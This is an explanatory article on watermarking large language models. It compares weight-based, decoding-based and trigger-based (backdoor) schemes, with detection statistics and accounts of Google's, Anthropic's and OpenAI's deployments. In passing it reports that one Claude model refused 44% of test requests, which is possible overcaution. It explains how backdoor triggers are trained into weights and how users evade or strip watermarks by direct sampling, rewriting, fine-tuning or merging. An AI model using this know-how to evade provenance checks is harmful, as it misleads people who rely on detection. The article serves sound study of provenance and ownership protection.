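# Watermarks in the weights of large language models, compared with trigger-based and decoding-based watermarks

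## What a language-model watermark is and where it can be placed

A language-model watermark is a signal that someone deliberately plants in a language model or its text so that a person with the right secret can detect it later. Most watermarks are invisible to ordinary users. The model's owner can put one in the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, in the model's response to a secret input, or in the procedure that picks each word. The location largely determines what the owner can prove with the watermark and how a user might evade it.

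Placement matters most for open-weight models, which many papers call "open-source". Anyone can download these models and run them with any software they choose, so a watermark that works only on the developer's servers cannot cover them. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the public proprietary frontier as of 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

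### From weights to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Typical vocabularies hold 50,000 tokens or more, according to Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, passes it through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a list of numbers, the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, and the product contains one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

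p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i))

Here l(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over all tokens i. A separate program, the decoder, then picks the next token. It either draws at random according to the probabilities or always takes the most likely token. It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the middle token's logit changes these to 47%, 47% and 6%. A single choice doesn't reveal the change, because the model might have chosen the middle token anyway. But if a secret rule favours certain tokens at hundreds of positions, those tokens appear more often than chance would explain, and someone who knows the rule can detect this by counting them.

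In a decoding-based watermark, the decoder adds the extra 1 just before the softmax step, and the weights stay unchanged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built theirs this way, with a secret "green list" of favoured tokens that changes from position to position. In a weight-based watermark, the owner alters the final matrix, or some earlier layer, so that the logit already comes out as 2 and any ordinary decoder produces marked text. The two methods could produce statistically identical text, but someone who downloads the model receives the altered weights and does not need to run the owner's decoder.

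A trigger-based watermark is also stored in the weights, but it appears only in the model's response to a secret input, such as a string that natural text almost never contains. The owner trains the model to give a predefined response to that input. The probabilities should not change for any other input. *R-CoT* (2026) credits the idea to 2018 work by Adi and others on neural networks in general. Researchers also call these marks backdoor watermarks because they use the same mechanism as a planted backdoor.

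### Proving ownership and tracing text

One reason owners watermark a model is to prove, in a dispute, that a copy is theirs. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model under the name Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that a business partner's employee had leaked. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and another from 2024, in which a team released a model derived from someone else's without attribution and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

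The other reason to watermark a model is to trace its text. A teacher with a suspicious essay, or a platform with many fake news articles, has only the writing to examine, not the model. The model's owner therefore needs a text watermark, a signal in the words that anyone with the detector can find.

A watermark's location does not determine its purpose. Xu and colleagues point out that several methods train a signal into a model's parameters solely to trace the model's text, and they count these as text watermarks. *Mark Your LLM*, a 2025 study of watermarks for open models, tests watermarks separately for two purposes, which it calls intellectual-property detection and output-text detection.

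Watermarks differ considerably in the access a checker needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish white-box access, where the checker can inspect the weights, from black-box access, where the checker can only send queries, with a grey-box range in between. A signature stored in the parameters requires white-box access, which a company running a stolen model behind a paid service is unlikely to grant. A trigger-based mark requires only queries. A text watermark can be checked without the weights or queries if enough text is available. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) makes this distinction between two marks for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Establishing ownership with one mark requires queries or the weights, while the other mark can be detected in ordinary output.

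Some detectors that examine only the text still need language models to run. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector doesn't need one, so a third party could operate it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) proposes a detector that compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The developer has to keep the original private and run the check for everyone else.

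A text watermark can also help in an ownership dispute, because the owner can query a suspect model and test what it writes. But an ownership watermark may not help identify generated text, because some appear only after a secret input and leave no trace in an ordinary essay.

### Keys, detectors and error rates

Every watermark needs a key and a detector. The key is a secret, often a number that seeds a pseudorandom generator, so that the tokens the watermark favours look random to outsiders but the owner can reproduce them exactly. The detector uses the key and the evidence to decide whether the watermark is present. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a text watermark for open models as a key, a function that turns the original weights and the key into marked weights, and a detector. A decoding-based watermark instead uses a function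 that changes the next-token probabilities.

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 texts by people and 1,000 by a watermarked model. If the owner sets the threshold so that 10 of the human texts exceed it, the false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. If 920 of the watermarked texts exceed it, the true positive rate (TPR) is 92%. Researchers would report this as a TPR of 0.92 at 1% FPR. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure for its trained-in watermark before anyone modifies the model. A TPR means little without the FPR, because a detector that flags every text has a TPR of 100%.

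A false positive rate of 1% is convenient for comparing methods but high for accusing people. A university that screened 50,000 honest essays at that rate would flag about 500 of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter threshold, with a calculated false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, which would flag one or two of those essays. They still detected 98.4% of the watermarked 200-token passages in their test. They can calculate the rate because they know how many favoured tokens to expect by chance. Xue and colleagues have no such formula, so they set their threshold at the score that 99% of a sample of human texts fall below. The reliability of that threshold depends on how closely the sample resembles the texts tested later.

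A watermark also lowers the quality of the text, which researchers usually measure by perplexity. A second language model assigns a probability to each token in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If every token had a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which researchers take as a rough sign of better quality. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 5.65 for English text with a decoding-based watermark, using Llama-2-13B as the judge. Repetitive text is easy to predict and can score well while being useless, so the paper also counts repeated three-token sequences.

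### Changing the weights, and avoiding the mark without changing them

People who download a model rarely leave it as it was. Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed the literature and the popular models on Hugging Face, and found four main kinds of modification:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually to suit the model to a particular domain or to make it follow instructions. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a compact update with far fewer adjustable numbers.
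- Pruning sets selected weights to zero in order to save memory.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, commonly in 8 or 4 bits each, which rounds them.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the old ones.

Any of these changes can weaken a watermark, usually without anyone intending it. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, generally made to combine skills or to keep a model from forgetting old ones. Removal is therefore best understood as any change to the weights that stops the detector from finding the mark, whether or not that was the aim. Durability is how well a watermark survives changes to the weights.

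Bypass means avoiding the watermark without changing the weights. A user can do this most simply by running a downloaded model with a standard decoder instead of the owner's, or by rewriting the output. Text robustness measures how well a text watermark survives edits such as paraphrase, deletion or translation. A watermark can do well on this measure and still be easy to remove by changing the weights, or the reverse. Xue and colleagues also distinguish text-level from weight-level evasion, and *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026) notes that users of an open-weight model can change its parameters or its decoding.

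These distinctions reconcile two claims about decoding-based watermarks that seem to contradict each other. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) states that these watermarks survive merging because they do not depend on the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that none of them is durable in an open model, because a user can change the sampling procedure. Both claims are correct, since merging does not affect a watermark that the decoder adds, and a user who controls the decoder can remove it without merging anything. The 2024 paper also notes that whoever downloads the weights decides how to decode.

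Controllability is the owner's ability to decide when a watermark appears, how strong it is, which copy carries which mark, and when the watermark ends. Authors often mean only one of these. Bakshi and colleagues, for example, define controllability as the ability to adjust the balance between signal strength and text quality.

### The claim behind the three-way comparison

The comparison between the three placements goes back to *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). They planted a mark in the weights that shows when the model runs at full precision and disappears when the user quantizes the model to 8 bits. They called this "more controllable" than a trigger-based watermark, because the quantized model is free of the mark, whereas an owner may have no proper way to remove a trigger after training it in. They also argued that decoding-based watermarks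 rely on a special decoder, an extra module that users can easily bypass.

The argument about decoders has held up well for open-weight models. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats it three years later in almost the same terms. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where users have no access to the decoder.

The argument about control concerns only the ability to produce a version of the model without the mark, not control over the mark's strength or the ability to give each customer a different mark. Li and colleagues compared different ways of planting their quantization mark but did not test it against existing trigger-based or decoding-based watermarks. They also concede that further pre-training easily erases the mark, so a design that is hard to bypass may still be easy to remove. Song and colleagues see a similar weakness in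 weight-based marks more broadly, since fine-tuning alters the parameters that carry the evidence, but they add that fine-tuning can overwrite trigger-based marks too. The claim that weight-based watermarks offer more control and less opportunity for evasion therefore still needs testing, and the results may well differ from one weight-based design to the next.

### Four weight-based designs

"Weight-based" covers at least four designs, which have little in common beyond the fact that the owner changes the parameters.

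In its oldest sense, a weight watermark is a string of bits that the owner writes into the model's parameters as a signature. The owner needs a secret key and the suspect copy's weights to recover it. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) uses "weight-based" for this design only. Owners can use this kind of watermark to support a claim to a model, but not to trace an essay to the model that generated it.

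Li and colleagues put their mark in the quantization gap, the small difference between a full-precision weight and its rounded version. Running the model at full precision reveals the mark, without any need to read the parameters. The mark is meant to be visible, as a notice to users who depart from the intended use. Li and colleagues also built a version that needs a secret input, which makes it a trigger-based watermark inside the quantization gap.

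A trained-in text watermark is a pattern of word choice that the model learns during training. The most common method is watermark distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model whose output carries a decoding-based watermark. The student then produces watermarked text under any ordinary decoder, and the teacher's detector works on that text.

The owner can also try to get marked text without such training by editing the weights directly. One method adds random noise to the scores in the final layer, another adds noise to a chosen subset of existing weights, and OpenStamp adds a calculated offset to the final matrix. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that embedding a watermark with either noise-based method takes fewer resources than training one in, but that one method requires a change to the model's architecture and the other requires a detector that uses more resources.

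The group a watermark belongs to depends on whether one classifies it by how the owner inserts it or by how a checker detects it. Song and colleagues class BadEdit, which edits parameters directly, as a parameter-space watermark. Liu and colleagues group watermarks inserted by editing with other trigger-based watermarks if a secret input reveals them. Grouping by detection is more useful for questions of access and bypass, because the checker must send the secret input regardless of how the owner inserted the watermark.

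Papers use the words "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues note that one paper calls its trigger-based method "instructional fingerprinting" while another uses the term "backdoor watermarking". They reserve "fingerprint" for traits that a model has anyway, such as regularities in its weights or habits in its answers, and "watermark" for signals that someone embeds. Xu and colleagues instead use "fingerprint" as the general term and call a trigger-based watermark an "invasive fingerprint". Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models*, use "LLM watermarking" to cover tracing, copyright protection and the recognition of AI-written content. Song and colleagues include HuRef and REEF among their parameter-space watermarks, although both methods only compare features a model already has. Liu and colleagues' distinction has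 the advantage that one can check whether someone altered the model or its decoder to create the signal. Under this distinction, trigger-based marks are watermarks even if their inventors call them fingerprints.

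## Watermarks added while the model chooses words

Decoding-based watermarks are the kind that AI companies have put into large public services. Each is a short procedure that the decoder runs once per token. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides them into logit-based schemes, which change the scores before softmax converts them to probabilities, and sampling-based schemes, which change only how the decoder draws from the probabilities. The green-list scheme is the standard logit-based example.

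### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a strict version. Before choosing each token, the decoder applies a hash function to the previous token, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. That number seeds a random number generator that splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the decoder may choose only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists will write a red token about half the time, so the chance of writing T tokens with no red ones is 1 in 2^T.

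The strict rule works badly where a word has no substitute. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but under half of all possible keys "Obama" would be red in that position, and the model could never write the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore use a softer rule with two settings: γ, the share of the vocabulary that is green, and δ, the amount added to each green logit. For every token:

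1. The model computes its logits from the prompt and the text so far.
2. The decoder hashes the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, with the secret key, and seeds a random generator with the result.
3. The generator marks a share γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
4. The decoder adds δ to the logit of every green token.
5. The softmax function turns the changed logits into probabilities, and the decoder draws the next token.

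A green token k then has the probability

p̂(k) = exp(l(k) + δ) / [Σ_red exp(l(i)) + Σ_green exp(l(i) + δ)]

A red token has the same denominator, but its numerator is only exp(l(k)).

The detector repeats steps 2 and 3 for each token of a suspect text and counts the green ones. It needs neither the prompt nor the model. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, each token had a chance γ of being green, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count G exceeds the expected one:

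z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.25, an unmarked 200-token text would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. Under the normal approximation, an unmarked text would score this high about 3 times in 100 billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which 75 green tokens would be enough to reach. A short text can be just as conclusive if the mark is strong. One of their examples has only 36 tokens, of which 28 are green, compared with the 9 expected by chance.

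The calculation treats each token as a separate trial, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist who writes the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid such false alarms by counting each repeated sequence only once.

### Schemes that keep the model's own probabilities

Adding δ changes the model's word choices, even when averaged over many keys. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%, that δ is 2, and that each key makes exactly one of the two words green, with equal chance. The probability of "grey" rises to 98.5% when "grey" is green and falls to 55% when "overcast" is green. The average is 77%, so the watermarked model uses "overcast" more often than the original model would. A smaller δ reduces this distortion but makes the watermark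 harder to detect.

Distribution-preserving schemes, which many papers call distortion-free or non-distortionary, leave each token's probability unchanged on average over all possible keys. An ordinary decoder uses random numbers to draw each token, and these schemes replace them with pseudorandom numbers that the key holder can reproduce. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces these schemes to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

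In Aaronson's scheme, usually called Gumbel sampling, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token k a number r(k) between 0 and 1. The decoder picks the token with the largest value of

r(k)^(1/p(k))

where p(k) is the model's probability for that token. Take three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and suppose their numbers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The formula gives about 0.36, 0.65 and 0.003, so the decoder picks the middle token. An unlikely token needs a number very close to 1 to win. The exponent is chosen so that each token wins with probability exactly p(k) when the numbers are uniformly random. This follows from a standard fact about waiting times: −ln r(k) / p(k) behaves like the wait for an event that occurs at rate p(k), the winning token is the one with the shortest wait, and the chance of coming first is proportional to the rate.

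To detect the mark, the key holder recomputes r for each token in the text. In unmarked text these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they cluster towards 1. A common score adds up −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. One practical drawback is that the key and the context fully determine each token, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same response unless the provider adds another source of variation.

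A scheme by Kuditipudi and others takes its random numbers from a long secret list instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. Each response starts at a random place in the list and uses the next entry for each new token. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) classes this scheme as "fixed-sampling". Anthropic compares its own watermark to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit. That analogy fits the secret list better, because Claude's watermark derives its randomness from the key and the few words before.

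With a fixed list, changing one word does not alter the random numbers behind the neighbouring words, and the detector can realign the text with the list after someone inserts or deletes a word. However, the detector has to search for the starting place, which takes more computation than counting green tokens. The length of the list also limits variety. A list with 256 entries has 256 starting places, so it allows at most 256 different responses to a prompt.

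### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's distribution-preserving scheme. The decoder hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed. It then uses the seed to compute a value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary for each layer of a knockout tournament.

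With three layers, the decoder draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token may appear more than once. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the token with the higher first-layer value in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the remaining four in pairs by their second-layer values, and the last two by their third-layer values. The remaining candidate becomes the next token.

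Matches between two candidates preserve the model's distribution. If the model gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%, two draws produce "grey" twice in 81% of cases, "overcast" twice in 1%, and one of each in 18%. Averaged over keys, each word wins half of the mixed matches, so "grey" wins 81% + 9% = 90% of the time. With three candidates in a match, "grey" wins about 88% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want a stronger signal and will accept some loss of quality.

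The detector averages the values of the tokens that actually appear in the text. If g(t, j) is the value of token t in layer j, the score of a text with T tokens and m layers is

Score = (1/mT) Σ g(t, j)

Unmarked text scores about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. More layers give more evidence per token, but each layer uses up some of the remaining randomness, so later layers add less. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates per token, so a faster implementation computes the result for the whole vocabulary at once. With this implementation, watermarking raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds on Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model.

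This guarantee covers one token at a time. If the same four tokens recur in a response, they produce the same seed and the watermark favours the same words, which can push the model into repetitive loops. SynthID-Text therefore doesn't apply the watermark when a context repeats, a step called repeated-context masking. Masking within a response extends the guarantee from single tokens to the whole response. Extending it to many responses would require the provider to store contexts from earlier responses too, which requires more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues chose the single-response guarantee, and they report that responses to the same prompt become somewhat less varied as a result.

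A test in Google's Gemini chatbot measured the watermark's effect on quality by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The rates count only the responses that users chose to rate, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives little detail, so the test could miss harm that users don't notice or that affects a few specialised tasks. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

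In the same paper, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling in texts of equal length. Its advantage was larger when the model had fewer plausible words to choose from.

### Where providers use these watermarks in 2026

Google added SynthID-Text to Gemini after the live test. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Google now marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, and a code of practice on how to do so has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic.

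Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models released since that date. It applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. It is also adding the mark to older models. According to Desyatirikov, its public list included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 8 November.

In October, OpenAI began using a text watermark called textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it covers eligible output in the EU and that API customers elsewhere can opt in. OpenAI also uses SynthID, but for images and audio. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text marking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

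A provider works with a limited set of keys, so the average over all possible keys is a poor guide to what an outsider might notice. Under a fixed key, a given context always favours the same words. Desyatirikov tried to detect this in Claude from prompts and responses alone. In his test, the model copies a sentence containing a string of digits and then chooses one of four fruits, and he checks whether the choice depends on the digits. Ten early versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. A copy of SynthID-Text on a small open model suggested one possible reason. If the decoder counts contexts in the prompt as already used, repeated-context masking switches the watermark off at the word the test measures.

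In a redesigned test, Fable's choice of fruit clearly depended on the digits. The probability of the chosen fruit varied by 0.57 across contexts, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that Anthropic did not then list as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusals also depended on the digits, so the result was inconclusive under Desyatirikov's own rules. In the same test, the probability also varied by 0.59 in an unmarked open model. The best evidence that he had found the watermark came after Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked, when one of them showed a shift of the same size with no refusals. Outsiders may therefore be able to detect a distribution-preserving watermark without the key, but so far this has taken thousands of queries and left considerable doubt.

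### Text that leaves little room for choice

All of these schemes need the model to have a real choice between words. Entropy measures this choice, and is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and low when one token is almost certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two low-entropy examples, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the opening of a standard loop in code. A person and a model would continue either one the same way, and a watermark that forced a different continuation would introduce an error.

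The green-list rule has less effect when the model strongly favors one word. With δ = 2 and two equally likely words, one green and one red, the decoder picks the green word 88% of the time. If a red word starts with a probability of 99%, the decoder still picks it at least 93% of the time. The text stays correct, but that position provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

Tournament sampling has the same limit. A match influences the outcome only if its two candidates are different tokens. In the first layer, the winner's average value is 0.5 plus a quarter of the chance that two draws differ. This is 0.625 when two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.505 when one token has a 99% probability, which is hard to tell from the 0.5 of unmarked text. In Gumbel sampling, a token with probability 1 is always chosen, whatever its random number. Dathathri and colleagues therefore specify a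 temperature above zero, where temperature controls how much the decoder's choices vary. A green-list mark can survive without random sampling, because the added δ can change which token has the highest score.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues quantify the limit with a measure they call spike entropy, which is lowest when a single token has all the probability:

S(p, z) = Σ p(k) / (1 + z·p(k))

Here z is a constant that depends on γ and δ, not the detector's z-score. If a text has an average spike entropy of at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

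γαT·S* / (1 + (α − 1)γ), with α = exp(δ)

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tests the formula on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the formula guarantees about 142 green tokens. The passages contained 159.5 on average, and the detection threshold was about 128. Every passage in the top three quarters for spike entropy passed the threshold. In the typical miss, the model had reproduced memorised human writing almost word for word.

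*BiMark* (2025), a later distribution-preserving scheme, points out that the z-score threshold determines the false positive rate, but the rate of missed detections depends on the model's entropy. An owner can therefore promise that few human texts will be flagged, but not that most machine texts will be. A negative result on low-entropy text, such as a page of code or a list of dates, is very weak evidence of who wrote it.

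Longer texts help because even a few real choices per page add up. For code, *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes SWEET, a variant of the green-list scheme that adds δ only where entropy is high and counts only those positions. This stops the many forced tokens from diluting the few informative ones. However, the detector must then estimate the entropy at each position, which requires a language model.

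The same limit affects light editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams who use Claude only to clean up a press release might leave an AI signature in it. Anthropic says the mark can sit only in words Claude chooses, so it may be undetectable if Claude corrects just a few commas. A translation carries the full mark, since Claude chooses every word.

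Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy in their next-token predictions, and that training on human feedback can lower it further. This may partly explain why current detection rates look lower than those in early papers. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% at a much stricter threshold, using text from OPT-1.3B. The comparison is loose because the schemes and kinds of text differ, but OPT-1.3B's next-token predictions are also far less certain than those of a 2026 model.

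### When the user runs the decoder

Low entropy weakens a decoding-based watermark, but a user who holds the weights can avoid it altogether. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the watermarking function takes the model's next-token probabilities as input, so anyone who has the weights can compute those probabilities and draw tokens from them directly, without running the function.

A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model gets unmarked text by default, without any attack or even an intention to evade, because ordinary software for running language models draws from the model's own probabilities unless someone configures it differently. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind has made SynthID-Text available on GitHub and Hugging Face. A business that wants to label its output can switch it on, but nobody can make other users of the same weights do so. Dathathri and colleagues concede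 that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models that people run themselves.

If an owner shipped the watermarking decoder with the weights, every user would also receive the secret key, because the decoder needs it. Wang and colleagues warn that disclosing a key lets adversaries imitate the watermark or remove it. Users could also still switch the watermark off, and the owner could no longer trust it where it did appear. A decoding scheme with a stronger signal, a more exact guarantee of quality or greater resistance to edits would not help, because it would still depend on the watermarking step having run. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that in an open-weight model the signal has to be in the probabilities the weights themselves produce, for instance because the owner has trained the model to imitate watermarked text.

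None of this is a problem for a provider who offers the model only through an interface. The user sends a prompt and receives finished text, while the weights, the probabilities and the key stay on the provider's servers. The user can't sample from the unmarked distribution unless the interface also returns the full token probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their scheme for proprietary models. The provider can keep control of the watermarking even when another company sells access. For example, Anthropic states that supported Claude models carry the watermark when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

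Users of a watermarked service can rewrite the text they receive, which weakens the watermark by an amount that depends on the scheme and how much they rewrite. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that people who want unmarked text can also get it from an open-weight model, and this becomes easier as the quality gap between open-weight models and watermarked services narrows.

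## Watermarks that appear only in response to secret inputs

A trigger-based watermark is a reply that a model is trained to give to a secret input. It is stored in the weights, so a user cannot avoid it by choosing a different decoder. The method began with image classifiers, which Adi and others trained in 2018 to give preset labels to a secret set of images. Because a language model can write any text instead of picking from a fixed list of labels, the owner has many more possible replies to choose from, but it is harder to estimate how likely an unrelated model is to give the same one.

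### Planting a trigger and checking for it

*Mark Your LLM* uses a very simple pair, in which the secret input contains "@@@" and the reply is "I am llama". The procedure is much the same for more elaborate designs:

1. The owner chooses one or more secret inputs and a reply to each.
2. The owner writes training examples that contain these pairs and mixes them with ordinary examples.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model on the mixture until it gives the replies reliably, and then releases it.
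4. To check a suspect service, the owner sends it the secret inputs as any customer could, and counts the matching replies.

The ordinary examples keep the model from drifting into nonsense while it memorises the pairs. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a recipe with five ordinary examples for every secret one and at most 60 examples in all. Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, also penalise unwanted changes directly. Their training minimises

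L = L(secret) + λ · L(ordinary)

The first term is large when the model gives the secret replies a low probability. The second is large when the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary questions differ from those of the original model. The coefficient λ, set to 1, balances the two terms.

Trigger-based watermarks usually reduce a model's quality only slightly. In "Mark Your LLM", planting the trigger during continued pre-training lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 66.1% to 65.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 72.9% to 72.0% for Llama 3 8B.

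An owner has to plant these marks before release. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, point out that nobody can add one to copies that have already leaked. Their method searches for altered multiple-choice questions that push the original model towards an unlikely answer and tests whether the suspect model gives the same answer, so it needs no planted mark.

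### From random strings to ordinary questions

The ten secret inputs in "Instructional Fingerprinting" are jumbles of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens. They all have the same reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog. No user will type such a string by accident, but a company that hosts a stolen copy can easily notice it. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, used GPT-5 mini to detect ownership checks in ordinary traffic. The model detected both the inputs and the replies of this scheme, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary messages.

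Chain & Hash, the scheme by Russinovich and colleagues, can use either random strings of ten tokens or sensible questions that people rarely ask as its secret inputs. Its main contribution is protection against false claims, in which a dishonest claimant questions somebody else's model, writes down its answers and presents them as secret pairs planted long ago. To prevent this, Chain & Hash selects the replies with a hash function instead of letting the claimant choose them. The function takes in the question, the complete set of questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". The last byte of its output, a number from 0 to 255, selects the reply. Changing a word in any question changes the hash for every question, so all the replies are selected again.

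Russinovich and colleagues calculate that a forger has at most a (1/256)^k chance of guessing the replies to all k questions. However, their verification rule accepts two matches out of ten, so a forger who tries many sets of questions has a considerably better chance of passing. If two parties claim the same model, the one who can show a mark in the earliest published version has the stronger claim under the scheme.

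Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Turning Your Strength into Watermark*, hide the mark in useful knowledge. They write the word "Watermark" as a list of character codes, beginning 87, 97, 116, and put the list into ten short Python functions as sample data. When someone asks the marked model for a sorting function, it returns working code that sorts those numbers. Both the request and the answer look normal. But anyone who happens to ask for one of the marked functions also receives the mark.

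*CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over two turns of a conversation. A user might first write that they don't like drinking water and then mention having drunk three bottles of it that day. The contradiction produces the secret reply, rather than any particular word. The training data includes a "suppression set" of conversations that start the same way but stay consistent, which teaches the model to answer these normally. Because the model learns a rule, the owner can write new contradictions for each check. *DNF* (2026) similarly combines a writing style with a meaning, and both have to be present. The style makes the meaning seem natural in context.

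Other recent designs need no unusual input. Gloaguen and colleagues use a whole language as the trigger. They train the model to favour green-list tokens when it answers in French and to keep its original probabilities elsewhere. To check for the watermark, the owner asks up to 1,000 ordinary French questions, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. They estimate that this check costs about $0.20.

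*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary mathematics or medical questions and places the mark in how the answer expresses its conclusion. Its scheme, PROSE, describes a sentence by its concepts and the relations between them rather than its exact words. The owner keeps a private set of these patterns, such as particular ways of relating a calculation to its result. A second model writes training answers that end in one of the patterns, and a program discards those that don't match closely enough. The owner trains the model on the rest, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it new questions from the same subject, and an automated judge decides how many conclusions fit a pattern.

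### How many matches are enough

Suppose an owner sends 20 secret questions to a suspect model, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one. If the questions are independent, the probability of at least m accidental matches among n questions is

P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to n

Here p is the chance of a match on one question, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. For exactly five matches, the formula gives 15,504 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^15, or about 1.3 in a million. Including six or more matches raises the total to about 1.4 in a million. Five matches would therefore be strong evidence that the suspect model is a copy, even though it missed 15 of the 20 questions.

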